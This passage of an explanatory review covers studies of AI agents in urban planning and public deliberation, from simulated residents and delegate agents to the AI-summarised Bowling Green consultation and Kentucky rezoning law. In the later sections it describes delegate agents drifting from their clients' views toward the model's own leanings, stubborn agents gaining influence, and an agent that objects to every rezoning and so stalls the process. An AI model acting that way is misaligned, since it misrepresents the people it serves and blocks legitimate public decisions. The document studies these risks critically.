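The rest of the reward made the agents consider more than their own gains. Resident agents gave priority to parcels within a 15-minute walk, and each repeat win of the same request was worth half as much as the one before. All agents earned more when the district had a dense and varied mix of uses. The system was "consensus-based" because agents also lost points when one income group won more votes than the others, or when professionals won more than residents.

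| Method | District-wide score (higher is better) | Unfairness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One trained planner decides | 1.018 | 40,532 |
| Agents vote selfishly, without training | 0.962 | 35,328 |
| Agents trained with the consensus reward | 1.019 | 34,775 |

The trained agents matched the single planner on the district-wide score and had a much better unfairness score. But most of that improvement came from letting the groups vote, since selfish voting was less than 2% worse. The unfairness score also measures only how evenly the groups got their way, so a group that wins ten votes on minor parcels looks better served than one that wins a single vote on the parcel it cares about most.

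The resulting plan turned the core of Kendall Square into one continuous green space and put shops on vacant land to the north. Qian and colleagues call it idealised and accept that the single planner's more cautious version would be easier to carry out. They report that the plan raised "sustainability" by 167%, but no residents judged it, and "sustainability" here meant the density of green and commercial space, which the reward already encouraged.

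### Agents built from interviews

Gao, Xu and Dao (2024), in *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, simulated the same district with eight agents running on GPT-4 Turbo. To give the agents values, they interviewed local people and summarised their lives and opinions as instructions. The agents included a student, a resident, a local business, a property developer and an advocate for people on low incomes.

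The agents discussed what to do with a 14-acre site in Kendall Square. In the simulation, the city could afford low-income housing or a shopping mall, but not both. A ninth agent, playing the government, introduced the two options and passed each agent's comments to the others. Each stakeholder then scored both options from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each version of the simulation three times.

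Most agents rated the housing highly and the mall poorly. Adding personal details to the instructions made their opinions more distinct overall, but six of the eight, including the property developer, also became more favourable to the housing. Gao and colleagues suggest that the agents had listened to one another's arguments. They also report two faults. The agents gave way more easily than real stakeholders would, despite instructions to consider their own benefit, and they seemed to share a moral outlook that made them wary of injustice.

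This outlook didn't come only from the discussion. According to its instructions, the student agent sometimes felt unsafe around homeless people and wanted a convenient, safe place to study and meet friends, so it might have chosen the mall. Yet when the researchers questioned it alone, it backed the housing, partly because this might reduce homelessness and make the area safer. A real student might agree, but the researchers didn't compare the agents' scores with scores from the people they had interviewed, so they couldn't tell whether the agent was representing the student or the language model's own leanings.

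The simulation also left out much of what makes planning difficult. The researchers, drawing on an interview with a former Boston planning director, describe lobbying officials before the vote as an important step for anyone proposing a scheme. The agents could not lobby anyone or delay the decision, and they had no money at stake.

### A thousand simulated residents

Interviews take time, so Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, generated simulated residents from census data. They created 1,000 agents for each of two crowded Beijing districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. Every agent had an age, a sex, an education level, a family size and a home address. Some also had special circumstances, such as living alone in old age or caring for a sick relative. Each agent listed the three to five types of facility it needed most.

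A planner agent, running on a version of GPT-4 that could read maps, first assigned a use to each of 42 areas. The researchers then divided the district into four communities and held a "fishbowl" discussion in each. In every round, a new set of 50 residents commented on the plan while the others received a summary. After three rounds, the planner revised that community's part of the plan.

The main measure, called satisfaction, was the average share of an agent's needs that it could meet within 500 metres of home. The agents' plan scored 0.787 in Huilongguan and 0.778 in Dahongmen. Plans by a team of eight professional planners scored 0.650 and 0.631.

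This comparison favours the agents, because the planner agent received the residents' comments and the professionals didn't. A plan can also score well by chance. In Dahongmen, assigning land uses at random scored 0.690, higher than the professionals scored. Scattering schools, clinics and parks puts one of each near many homes, so a high score is weak evidence that a plan would work as a neighbourhood.

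The discussion seemed to help. When agents reported their opinions without hearing anyone else's, satisfaction and a similar score for disadvantaged groups fell by 4% to 6%. Politeness can't fully explain the drop, because the scores depended on needs the agents had listed separately. In Huilongguan, a few residents asked for new facilities, others supported them in later rounds, and the planner changed the map. A fourth round brought no further improvement.

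However, the agents rarely faced painful choices. The system kept all existing homes and the main green areas, treated everything else as vacant, and offered eight possible uses, none of them housing, so the rail yard's central dispute between homes and open space could not arise. Nobody stood to lose a shop or workplace either, although real people presumably used many of the "vacant" areas.

Zhou and Jin acknowledge that they left out land ownership, building costs and higher-level plans. A related paper, *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024), has the same omissions and says it aims to support real citizens, not replace them. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, blurs that distinction by classifying planning with simulated residents as "participatory", even though no real resident has to take part.

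### Newer simulations

In 2025, Pelcner, Marcolino and colleagues at Lancaster University and elsewhere published *Multi-Objective Quantile-Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning*, describing a system with separate agents for policymakers and local investors. They used maps of British land cover from 2015 to 2021. The investor agent looks at nearby land, proposes places to build, and earns a reward when an area becomes more attractive. Policymaker agents then score the proposals on three goals: avoiding bogs, mountains and heaths; preserving woodland and farmland; and building close to existing towns.

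The policymaker agents predict a range of possible results for each proposal instead of a single average. This could matter for hard-to-reverse decisions, because two sites with the same average result may carry very different risks of serious damage.

Pelcner and colleagues tested four sets of weights. One weighted the three goals equally, and the others gave half the weight to one goal and a quarter to each of the other two. The system beat three earlier methods on all the goals when the weights were equal. In the other tests, it clearly won only on the goal with the most weight, scoring 0.85 to the best rival's 0.80.

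The researchers chose the weights, and all the agents shared one overall reward, so the agents were cooperating rather than bargaining over different objectives. The system also learned society's preferences from which types of land already lie next to each other. This assumes people wanted the landscape they have, but some of it may reflect old ownership patterns or decisions that residents opposed.

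Another of the system's formulas defines well-being as the share of housing that is occupied, so a town with a severe housing shortage and no empty homes would get a perfect score. The researchers leave testing with real planners to future work.

*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with language models. A language model reads a district's population data, its map and a requested planning style, and sets targets such as how much land should be parks. A neural network then chooses a use for each area, and the language model raises the probability of the uses it recommends. The network's reward combines access to services, ecology, economic activity, fair access to schools and hospitals, and satisfaction scores from language models playing local stakeholders.

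In tests on three communities, the system roughly matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods on the calculated scores and scored higher on satisfaction. But language models both advised on the plans and simulated the stakeholders who rated them, so the satisfaction scores may partly reflect the models' bias toward certain kinds of plans.

The systems differ most in where they get people's values from:

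| System | Source of the agents' values | What counted as success | Human judgment of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting agents in Kendall Square | The researchers' own scores | A dense, varied district and evenly shared wins | None |
| Interview-based agents in Kendall Square | Summaries of interviews | Richer reasoning and more distinct opinions | None from the interviewees |
| Simulated residents in Beijing | Census data and a language model | Facilities close to simulated homes | None |
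| Policymaker and investor agents in the UK | Preset weights and existing land patterns | Scores on three environmental and planning goals | None |
| Intelli-Planner | Population data, a requested style and a language model | Four calculated scores and simulated satisfaction | Language models stood in for stakeholders |

### Systems that people use

Another approach keeps real people in the discussion and uses agents to support them. *PlanningConnect* describes a website with six agents that organise the conversation, point out conflicts, check whether ideas are feasible and summarise different views. Planning experts, decision-makers and representatives of the public each have their own version of the site, and people make the decisions.

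Ten people tried the system in a controlled comparison. Public representatives' share of the speaking time rose from 15% to 32%, and the share of their ideas that the group adopted rose from 20% to 60%. The share of conflicts resolved rose from 17% to 88%. These effects are large, but the sample is very small. Resolving more conflicts is an improvement only if the participants are satisfied with the outcomes and didn't agree just because they were tired of arguing.

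*CoDesignAI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly brings several residents or other stakeholders together at the earliest stage of a design, with AI agents acting as facilitators and experts in different fields. This division of work makes sense because residents know more than a language model about how they use a street, but few of them can quickly work out whether a drainage scheme is practical.

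A larger experiment tested how people use AI agents before they vote on a plan. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online to play citizens of an imaginary city. They considered a street redesign, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, that would replace some parking with bicycle lanes, benches and greenery. Half read a web page with pictures, and half watched a narrated 360-degree video with the same facts.

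Each participant then talked to two agents. One, Flo, used the city's planning documents to answer factual questions. The other, Gustavo, raised trade-offs and encouraged people to consider other points of view. Finally, participants voted on the redesign and could send the city their own suggestions.

People who had watched the video remembered more. In their conversations with the agents, they more often named the people who would benefit, and they gave more positive feedback about the project. Cities should be careful with that last result, because if presenting the same facts in an attractive video makes comments more favourable, an authority that wants approval could use one to influence the consultation before the conversations with the agents begin.

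The participants played the role of citizens and would never have to live with the redesign, so we can't tell from the experiment how the agents would handle a bitter local dispute. Hausladen and colleagues present the method as a way for cities to test information and agents on people before using either in a real consultation. That would be a sensible precaution, as long as the test included people who stood to lose something.

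### What averages hide

*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025), a study in Montreal, began with residents' judgments. The researchers worked with 35 people, including wheelchair users, older people, immigrants and LGBTQ+ residents. Twelve of them rated pictures of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, appearance and practicality. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven streets on 12 qualities.

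Participants sometimes disagreed sharply. Some LGBTQ+ participants gave one street, Rue Commune, a 4 for accessibility and a 3 for appearance, while wheelchair users gave it a 1 for both. Cobblestones can make a street unusable for someone in a wheelchair, even if people who walk over them easily find it attractive. Older participants worried about noise and crowds, so they tended to give lower ratings to the lively streets that LGBTQ+ participants liked.

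The raters then met in groups of three to five to discuss their scores. The discussions cleared up factual mistakes, such as whether a pavement had a ramp, but differences rooted in identity or experience remained. This result matches the distinction between beliefs and values in the dispute over Australia's Bloomfield Track. It also suggests that a mediator should settle the facts first and then see which disagreements remain.

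Mushkani and colleagues argue that these disagreements follow a pattern and that planners should stop averaging them away. The argument is convincing for accessibility, where a kerb has a definite effect on a wheelchair. The evidence for broader differences between groups is weaker, because each demographic group in the rating exercise had only two people.

A small invented example shows why averaging can be a problem. Suppose four groups rate two designs for a path through the rail yard.

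| Design | Ratings | Average | Product of gains above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobblestones | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Smooth paving | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

The cobblestones have the higher average rating even though one group can't use them. The smooth paving scores higher under Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the groups' gains, if a rating of 1 means the path is no better than having none. Mushkani and colleagues propose using Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and repeating the calculation as new disagreements come up. Each group would keep a record of its original views, so anyone could see when and why a decision overrode them.

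Their prototype is much simpler than this proposal. It takes six groups' ratings of one street for inclusivity (3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7) and starts from the plain average of 2.067. It then gives more weight to groups that are further from the average, which produces 2.224 after one round and 2.204 after a second. When participants had discussed the street themselves, they settled on 2.6, so the calculation moved only about a quarter of the way from the average to their rating.

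The prototype still computes a weighted average and involves no bargaining. The published weights fit a rule that sets each group's new weight halfway between its old weight and its share of the total disagreement. Such a rule rewards exaggeration. If the group that gave the street a 3.0 had claimed 4.0 instead, the plain average would have risen by 0.17, but the prototype's first adjusted result would have risen by 0.35.

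It also doesn't necessarily help the people a street serves badly. In this example, the group that liked the street most got the largest weight. Nash's rule would protect the worst-off group more directly, but the researchers point out that it assumes the groups negotiate on equal terms, which disadvantaged residents rarely do. They suggest that language-model agents could represent the groups in a future version, but they haven't tested this.

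### The rail yard, step by step

The following process is an invented illustration of how a town could combine these methods. No town has tried it.

The council appoints a neutral mediator, who lists the people affected by the rail yard, including some the two original groups had overlooked. Among these are families on the housing waiting list and wheelchair users who live nearby. AI agents interview the people on the list and ask why they hold their preferences. The housing group had demanded towers, but its members mainly want homes for families in temporary accommodation. The green-space group wants somewhere for children to play outdoors.

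The agents ask about a fifth plan, with one slim tower beside a large park, to find out whether the green-space group cares more about open space or low buildings. Most of the group like it, but a few strongly object to the tower's height. Each person reads the agent's summary of their views and corrects it. The objectors get their own agent, because averaging the group's views would hide their objection.

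Next, each agent estimates what the others want. The housing agent sees the green-space agent concede on height and guesses that the green-space agent cares most about open space. Language models tend to assume that a partner shares their priorities, so the mediator checks this guess with the green-space group before anyone relies on it. The group also claims that it could create a temporary meadow on its own, but the mediator finds that this would need the council's permission, so the group's walk-away value stays at zero.

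The agents then look for new plans. The slim tower with a large park is worth 10 points to the housing group and 5 to most of the green-space group, so it is better for both than the mid-rise (9 and 4). Its two scores have the largest sum of any plan (15) and the largest product (50). It also ties with the low-rise for the highest score for the group that gains less, and it gives each group 83% of its best possible gain. The groups can therefore support it without agreeing on a definition of fairness.

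An engineer chosen by both sides then finds contaminated soil under the tower site. Cleaning it up would leave money for fewer homes, so the plan's value to the housing group falls to 8.

| Plan | Gains (housing, green space) | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 12, 2 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| Mid-rise with a small park | 9, 4 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| Slim tower with a large park | 8, 5 | 13 | 5 | 40 |
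| Low-rise with a large park | 6, 5 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| Mostly park | 2, 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

The town can now rule out the low-rise, because the slim tower is better for the housing group and just as good for most of the green-space group. The towers again have the largest sum of scores, but the slim tower still has the largest product, so the choice depends on which idea of fairness the town accepts. The objectors would score the slim tower at only 1.

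Residents see the remaining plans on a map, with a plain statement of what each group would lose. They choose their favourites privately before they learn what anyone else thinks. The council also repeats the agents' discussion with a different language model. The new agents prefer the mid-rise, so the council tells residents that the agents' recommendation depends partly on the model. A wheelchair user then notices that the only entrance to the large park has steps, which no agent had mentioned, and the architect adds a ramp.

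The agents finish with a short report for the residents and the council. It sets out the facts everyone accepts, who would gain and lose from each plan, and the objectors' case against the tower in their own words. It also explains that the main unresolved question is how many homes would justify a smaller park. Representatives of the groups discuss the report in person with the mediator, and they can reject every plan on the list. Any agreement goes to the planning board, which holds its usual public hearing and makes the decision.

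## Can an AI agent speak for a resident, and who decides?

A council that finds AI agents useful for preparing a decision might start treating the agents' views as the residents' own. Whether that is justified depends on where each agent got its views, and the law determines how much weight the council can give those views.

### Three ways to represent a nurse

Suppose a nurse who rents a flat near the rail yard has to work during the public meeting. She could tell a delegate agent what she wants and send it in her place, as users of the Habermolt website do. The agent is supposed to express what one real person thinks, and she can correct or withdraw it.

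The council could instead have a language model play "a 34-year-old nurse who rents", much as the Beijing simulations built residents from census data. At best, this agent predicts what people like her tend to think. She never agreed to it and may not know it exists, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't give it permission to concede anything for her.

She could also post a comment on a website, where a language model would summarise it along with thousands of others. The summary is supposed to report what participants said, and it contains no information about people who didn't take part.

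| | Source of the views | What it should show | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate agent | One person's instructions | What that person thinks | That person |
| Simulated resident | Demographic data and a language model | What people of that description tend to think | Researchers, if they survey such people |
| Summary tool | Comments and votes | What participants said | Participants, if they can trace the summary back to the comments |

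The interview-based agents in Kendall Square used real people's words, but the researchers, rather than the interviewees, sent the agents into the discussion.

### An interview, then a discussion

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of delegate agents in policy discussions. Its "pluralistic agents" deliberate on behalf of people with different views. The topics came from AI policy, not planning. In the main task, a group divided a budget among four priorities. On the topic of privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data.

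The process has three steps:

1. An agent asks the person how to divide the budget, followed by two further questions.
2. Five agents discuss the budget in rounds, and each sends one message per round.
3. After every round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts or revises the budget.

The agents' instructions forbid them from inventing opinions for the people they represent, or accepting or rejecting proposals on their behalf. If the discussion disproves someone's reason for a view, that person's agent may argue for something else, but it must present this as a guess about what the person would think. This is a sensible response to the worry that an agent could adopt a position during deliberation that the person it represents has never considered.

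The researchers first tried the process on 368 simulated people whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions, agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own groups wrote, but also in 69% of policies from groups they had no part in. Much of the apparent success therefore depended little on whether a person was represented. Rules requiring human approval for some actions, for example, appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies.

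Anthis and colleagues then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

### What gives an agent influence

To measure influence, the researchers compared the group's final budget with the one each simulated person wanted. They added up the differences and subtracted half the total from 100 to get a similarity score. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity score is 80.

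In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated exact numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent relied on logic or emotion made no significant difference.

A second experiment, which used only Google's Gemini models, roughly indicates how large the effects are. The figures below for message length and cooperativeness assume each effect is steady across the whole range tested.

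| Change | Gain in similarity to the person's own budget (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative agent instead of most | 3.1 |
| Stating exact preferences | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

The advantage of a long-winded agent over a terse one was therefore more than half as large as the average person's gain from having an agent at all. Speaking last may have helped because the Policy Writer started drafting right afterwards.

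Giving every resident the same model may do little to make their agents equal, because the choice of model made the smallest difference in the Gemini experiment. A town that wants equal agents would also need to limit message length and rotate the speaking order. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because a resident may have good reason to want a stubborn representative.

### What participants thought

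Next, 746 American adults tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. By the same calculation, agents closed 58% of the gap when participants compared all three processes at the end, and only 40% in ratings collected while each process was under way.

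Agents also closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. No process included another human participant, so people can evidently consider a process fair even if nobody else's real views went into it.

The researchers asked participants whether their agent had represented them accurately and whether it had said anything they wouldn't have. Most were satisfied on both counts. But people may not notice what a fluent agent leaves out, so Project Swap's comparison of rankings was a stricter test.

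Accuracy also explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly. One participant felt that the agent "was steamrolled", and another complained of having no agency after such a short interview. But some people struggled to keep up with the AI participants in the direct discussion. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans.

Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent's discussion. This suggests that people learn slightly more by taking part. Some change would probably occur if people answered the same question twice without any discussion, but the study had no such comparison.

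People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. Since these agents also had more influence, a company selling agents would have two reasons to make them stubborn. If every resident had a stubborn agent, the advantage would cancel out and agreement would become harder. Relatedly, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process.

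### Can a simulation replace a resident?

A simulated resident doesn't represent a real person who could complain about it, so a town would have to check simulated residents against real people. Anthis and colleagues used simulated residents to develop the system and warn that these simulations are unlikely to match any particular population.

The evidence on how accurately language models simulate people is mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo in which language models predicted individuals' policy choices better than political orientation did. That is encouraging, but political orientation is a poor predictor of what someone wants on a rail yard. In the World Values Survey test by Xu and colleagues, all 18 models understated the differences between countries.

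A simulation's average accuracy can also hide its errors about a minority. If 950 of 1,000 residents like the cobbled path and the other 50, who use wheelchairs, do not, a simulation in which everyone likes it is right about 95% of residents and wrong about every wheelchair user. A random survey of 100 residents would include only about five wheelchair users, too few for a reliable check. The town would have to recruit more of them deliberately, and it could then ask them about the path instead of simulating their views.

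A simulation that starts out accurate can also drift. Anthis and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated. A town could test a delegate agent for this by asking it to rank the plans before and after the discussion, then having the client read the transcript and rank them again. If only the agent's ranking changes, it has stopped representing its client, but if both change in the same way, the arguments may have been persuasive. The test wouldn't work on a simulated resident, which has no client to ask.

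### What Bowling Green did

Real consultations have so far relied more on AI summaries than on delegate agents. One of the largest took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. The county has about 150,000 residents and expects to have 233,000 by 2050. Its elected head, Doug Gorman, had brought together around 100 local leaders to plan for this growth when, according to PBS, Google's Jigsaw unit approached him with a new AI tool called Sensemaker.

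Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents used Pol.is over a month in early 2025 to post about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Sensemaker then organised the material into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Sam Ford, whose company helped run the project, told StateScoop that the more successful a consultation is, the more daunting its results are to interpret. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts the saving at 28 days of work, though Google has an interest in reporting a large figure.

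Volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing and infrastructure, then reviewed the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. Ford's company merged the recommendations into nine priorities, which went to the Fiscal Court, the county's elected governing body, in April 2026. Gorman had told Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront drew over 80% positive feedback, and the plan includes it. On land use, the county promises to investigate a land trust, new zoning to protect farmland, and possible sites for denser housing. These are mostly commitments to study options, so it is too early to tell whether the consultation will change what developers build.

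The votes also feed into the area's next comprehensive plan, which is due in 2027 and guides zoning decisions. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) sorts the ideas into broad support, shared opposition and polarisation using a "consensus index", which measures how evenly support is spread across clusters of voters instead of simply counting it. Residents strongly supported protecting farmland and offering more varied housing, preferably on vacant or already developed land. Many accepted moderate density downtown, but residents were divided over high-rise towers and tended to dislike the idea of branding the city as an "AI capital".

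This is a good use of AI because it shows officials where they need more discussion. But the data are limited, because participants chose to take part and made up only about one in 20 county residents. Based on Google Cloud's count of 7,700 participants and 3,940 ideas, the average participant judged only around 3% of the ideas. Voting on each idea separately also hides trade-offs, since a resident can support both farmland and affordable homes without saying which they would choose for a particular field.

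Checking a summary is difficult too. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, tested whether small language models could identify the values, conflicts and agreements in six invented discussions about public safety. Two people first did the task by hand and found 84 items between them, but only 28 appeared on both lists. If careful readers disagree this much, a town can't assume that a summary has one correct version. Singh also had a language model grade the results, and its grades tended to be slightly lower when the scores based on the human lists were higher. Residents must be able to trace each claim in a summary to the comments behind it.

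### Who can rezone the land?

A developer who wants to build homes on a site like the rail yard may need a rezoning, which changes what the law allows there. The site's owner, the planning commission or the local legislative body can propose one in Warren County. The legislative body is either the Fiscal Court or a city's own legislature, depending on where the land is.

Under Kentucky's standard procedure, as published by FindLaw, the planning commission holds at least one public hearing. It then makes findings of fact and a recommendation, normally within 60 days. The findings must summarise the evidence from both supporters and opponents. The recommendation takes effect unless a majority of the legislative body's entire membership votes to override it.

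State law also allows a faster route. According to FindLaw, the commission's recommendation takes effect automatically unless, within 21 days, an aggrieved person asks the legislative body to decide or that body takes up the case itself. The City-County Planning Commission's *Warren County Joint Zoning Ordinance* (2020) lets each local legislative body choose between the two routes. The commission recommended amendments in March 2026 to clarify how the routes differ, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026).

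The 2020 ordinance requires the commission to publish a notice in a newspaper 7 to 21 days before the hearing and to post a sign on the site for the 14 days before it. The commission must also write to the owners of adjacent land and to every address within 200 feet, at least 14 days ahead. These rules serve the neighbours well, but a family on a housing waiting list across town would get no letter, even if it could end up living on the site.

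The decision also needs a legal reason, and agreement among the agents is not one of those listed in FindLaw's *Findings necessary for proposed map amendment; reconsideration*. The commission or legislative body must find that the rezoning agrees with the comprehensive plan. Failing that, it must find either that the existing zoning is inappropriate and the proposed zoning appropriate, or that major changes not anticipated in the plan have substantially altered the area.

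### Where agents' advice could enter

Agents' output could have the most influence while officials write the comprehensive plan. State law (2009 text, published by Justia) requires the planning commission to hold a public hearing on the plan and review it at least every five years. Agreement with the plan can justify a rezoning, so a mistake in an AI summary at this stage could affect decisions on many sites for years. The hearing on the plan is an important time for residents to challenge the summary.

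Agents could also help before a developer applies. The ordinance requires the applicant to meet planning staff first and to submit a general development plan. Agents could look for conditions that the developer and neighbours would both accept, such as a minimum size for the park. If officials approve the rezoning with those conditions, the conditions also bind later owners, which would give the compromise much firmer backing than a promise between agents.

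Someone could submit the agents' report as evidence at the hearing, but software has no vote under these procedures. A person who understands how the system worked should attend to answer questions about it.

On the faster route, an agent could watch for recommendations, tell the nurse that she has 21 days to act, and draft her request. But a single request is enough to send a case to the legislative body, so an agent that objected to every rezoning could make the faster route useless unless officials checked that a real person had a grievance.

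### Should towns offer residents an agent?

The best argument for delegate agents is that public meetings already leave many people out. A nurse may be at work during a hearing, and a family on a waiting list may not know about it. A short interview takes them a few minutes, and an agent can read a long drainage report that few residents would finish. Of the benefits Anthis and colleagues asked about, participants were most excited about help with technical subjects.

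Critics can reply that an agent is a poor substitute for attending a meeting, where residents can hear a neighbour's story, question the developer and change their minds. Most participants in the study preferred to speak for themselves. Some residents would otherwise have no say, though, and for them an agent should be compared with silence. The risk is that people who would have come to the meeting send an agent instead. A town could measure this by offering agents to a random half of its neighbourhoods and comparing attendance.

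Inequality is a harder problem, since Project Deal's participants didn't notice when they had weaker agents. A public service with one model, equal message lengths and a rotating speaking order would remove some of the inequality. Anthis and colleagues also suggest "speaking budgets", which give each agent a fixed number of contributions to use when it chooses. But experienced residents and developers would still learn which instructions work best. Confident speakers and paid lawyers already do better at public meetings, so agents would be an improvement only if they narrowed that gap. Nobody has yet tested this in a real planning dispute.

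The most serious objection is that AI agents can give a decision false legitimacy. An official could announce that 1,000 agents had debated the rail yard and backed the towers, which would sound like public consent even if the agents were simulations that shared one model's preferences. Public confidence in the process doesn't remove this risk. Google Cloud reports that 83% of surveyed residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan for Bowling Green, but that figure measures their confidence, not the report's accuracy.

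Supporters of agents can answer that honest labelling would solve much of this. A council could publish how many residents had instructed an agent, how many had read its final statement, and how many had approved it, leaving simulated residents out of all three counts. Few Habermolt users revised their agent's opinion, so the last two counts could be far smaller than the first.
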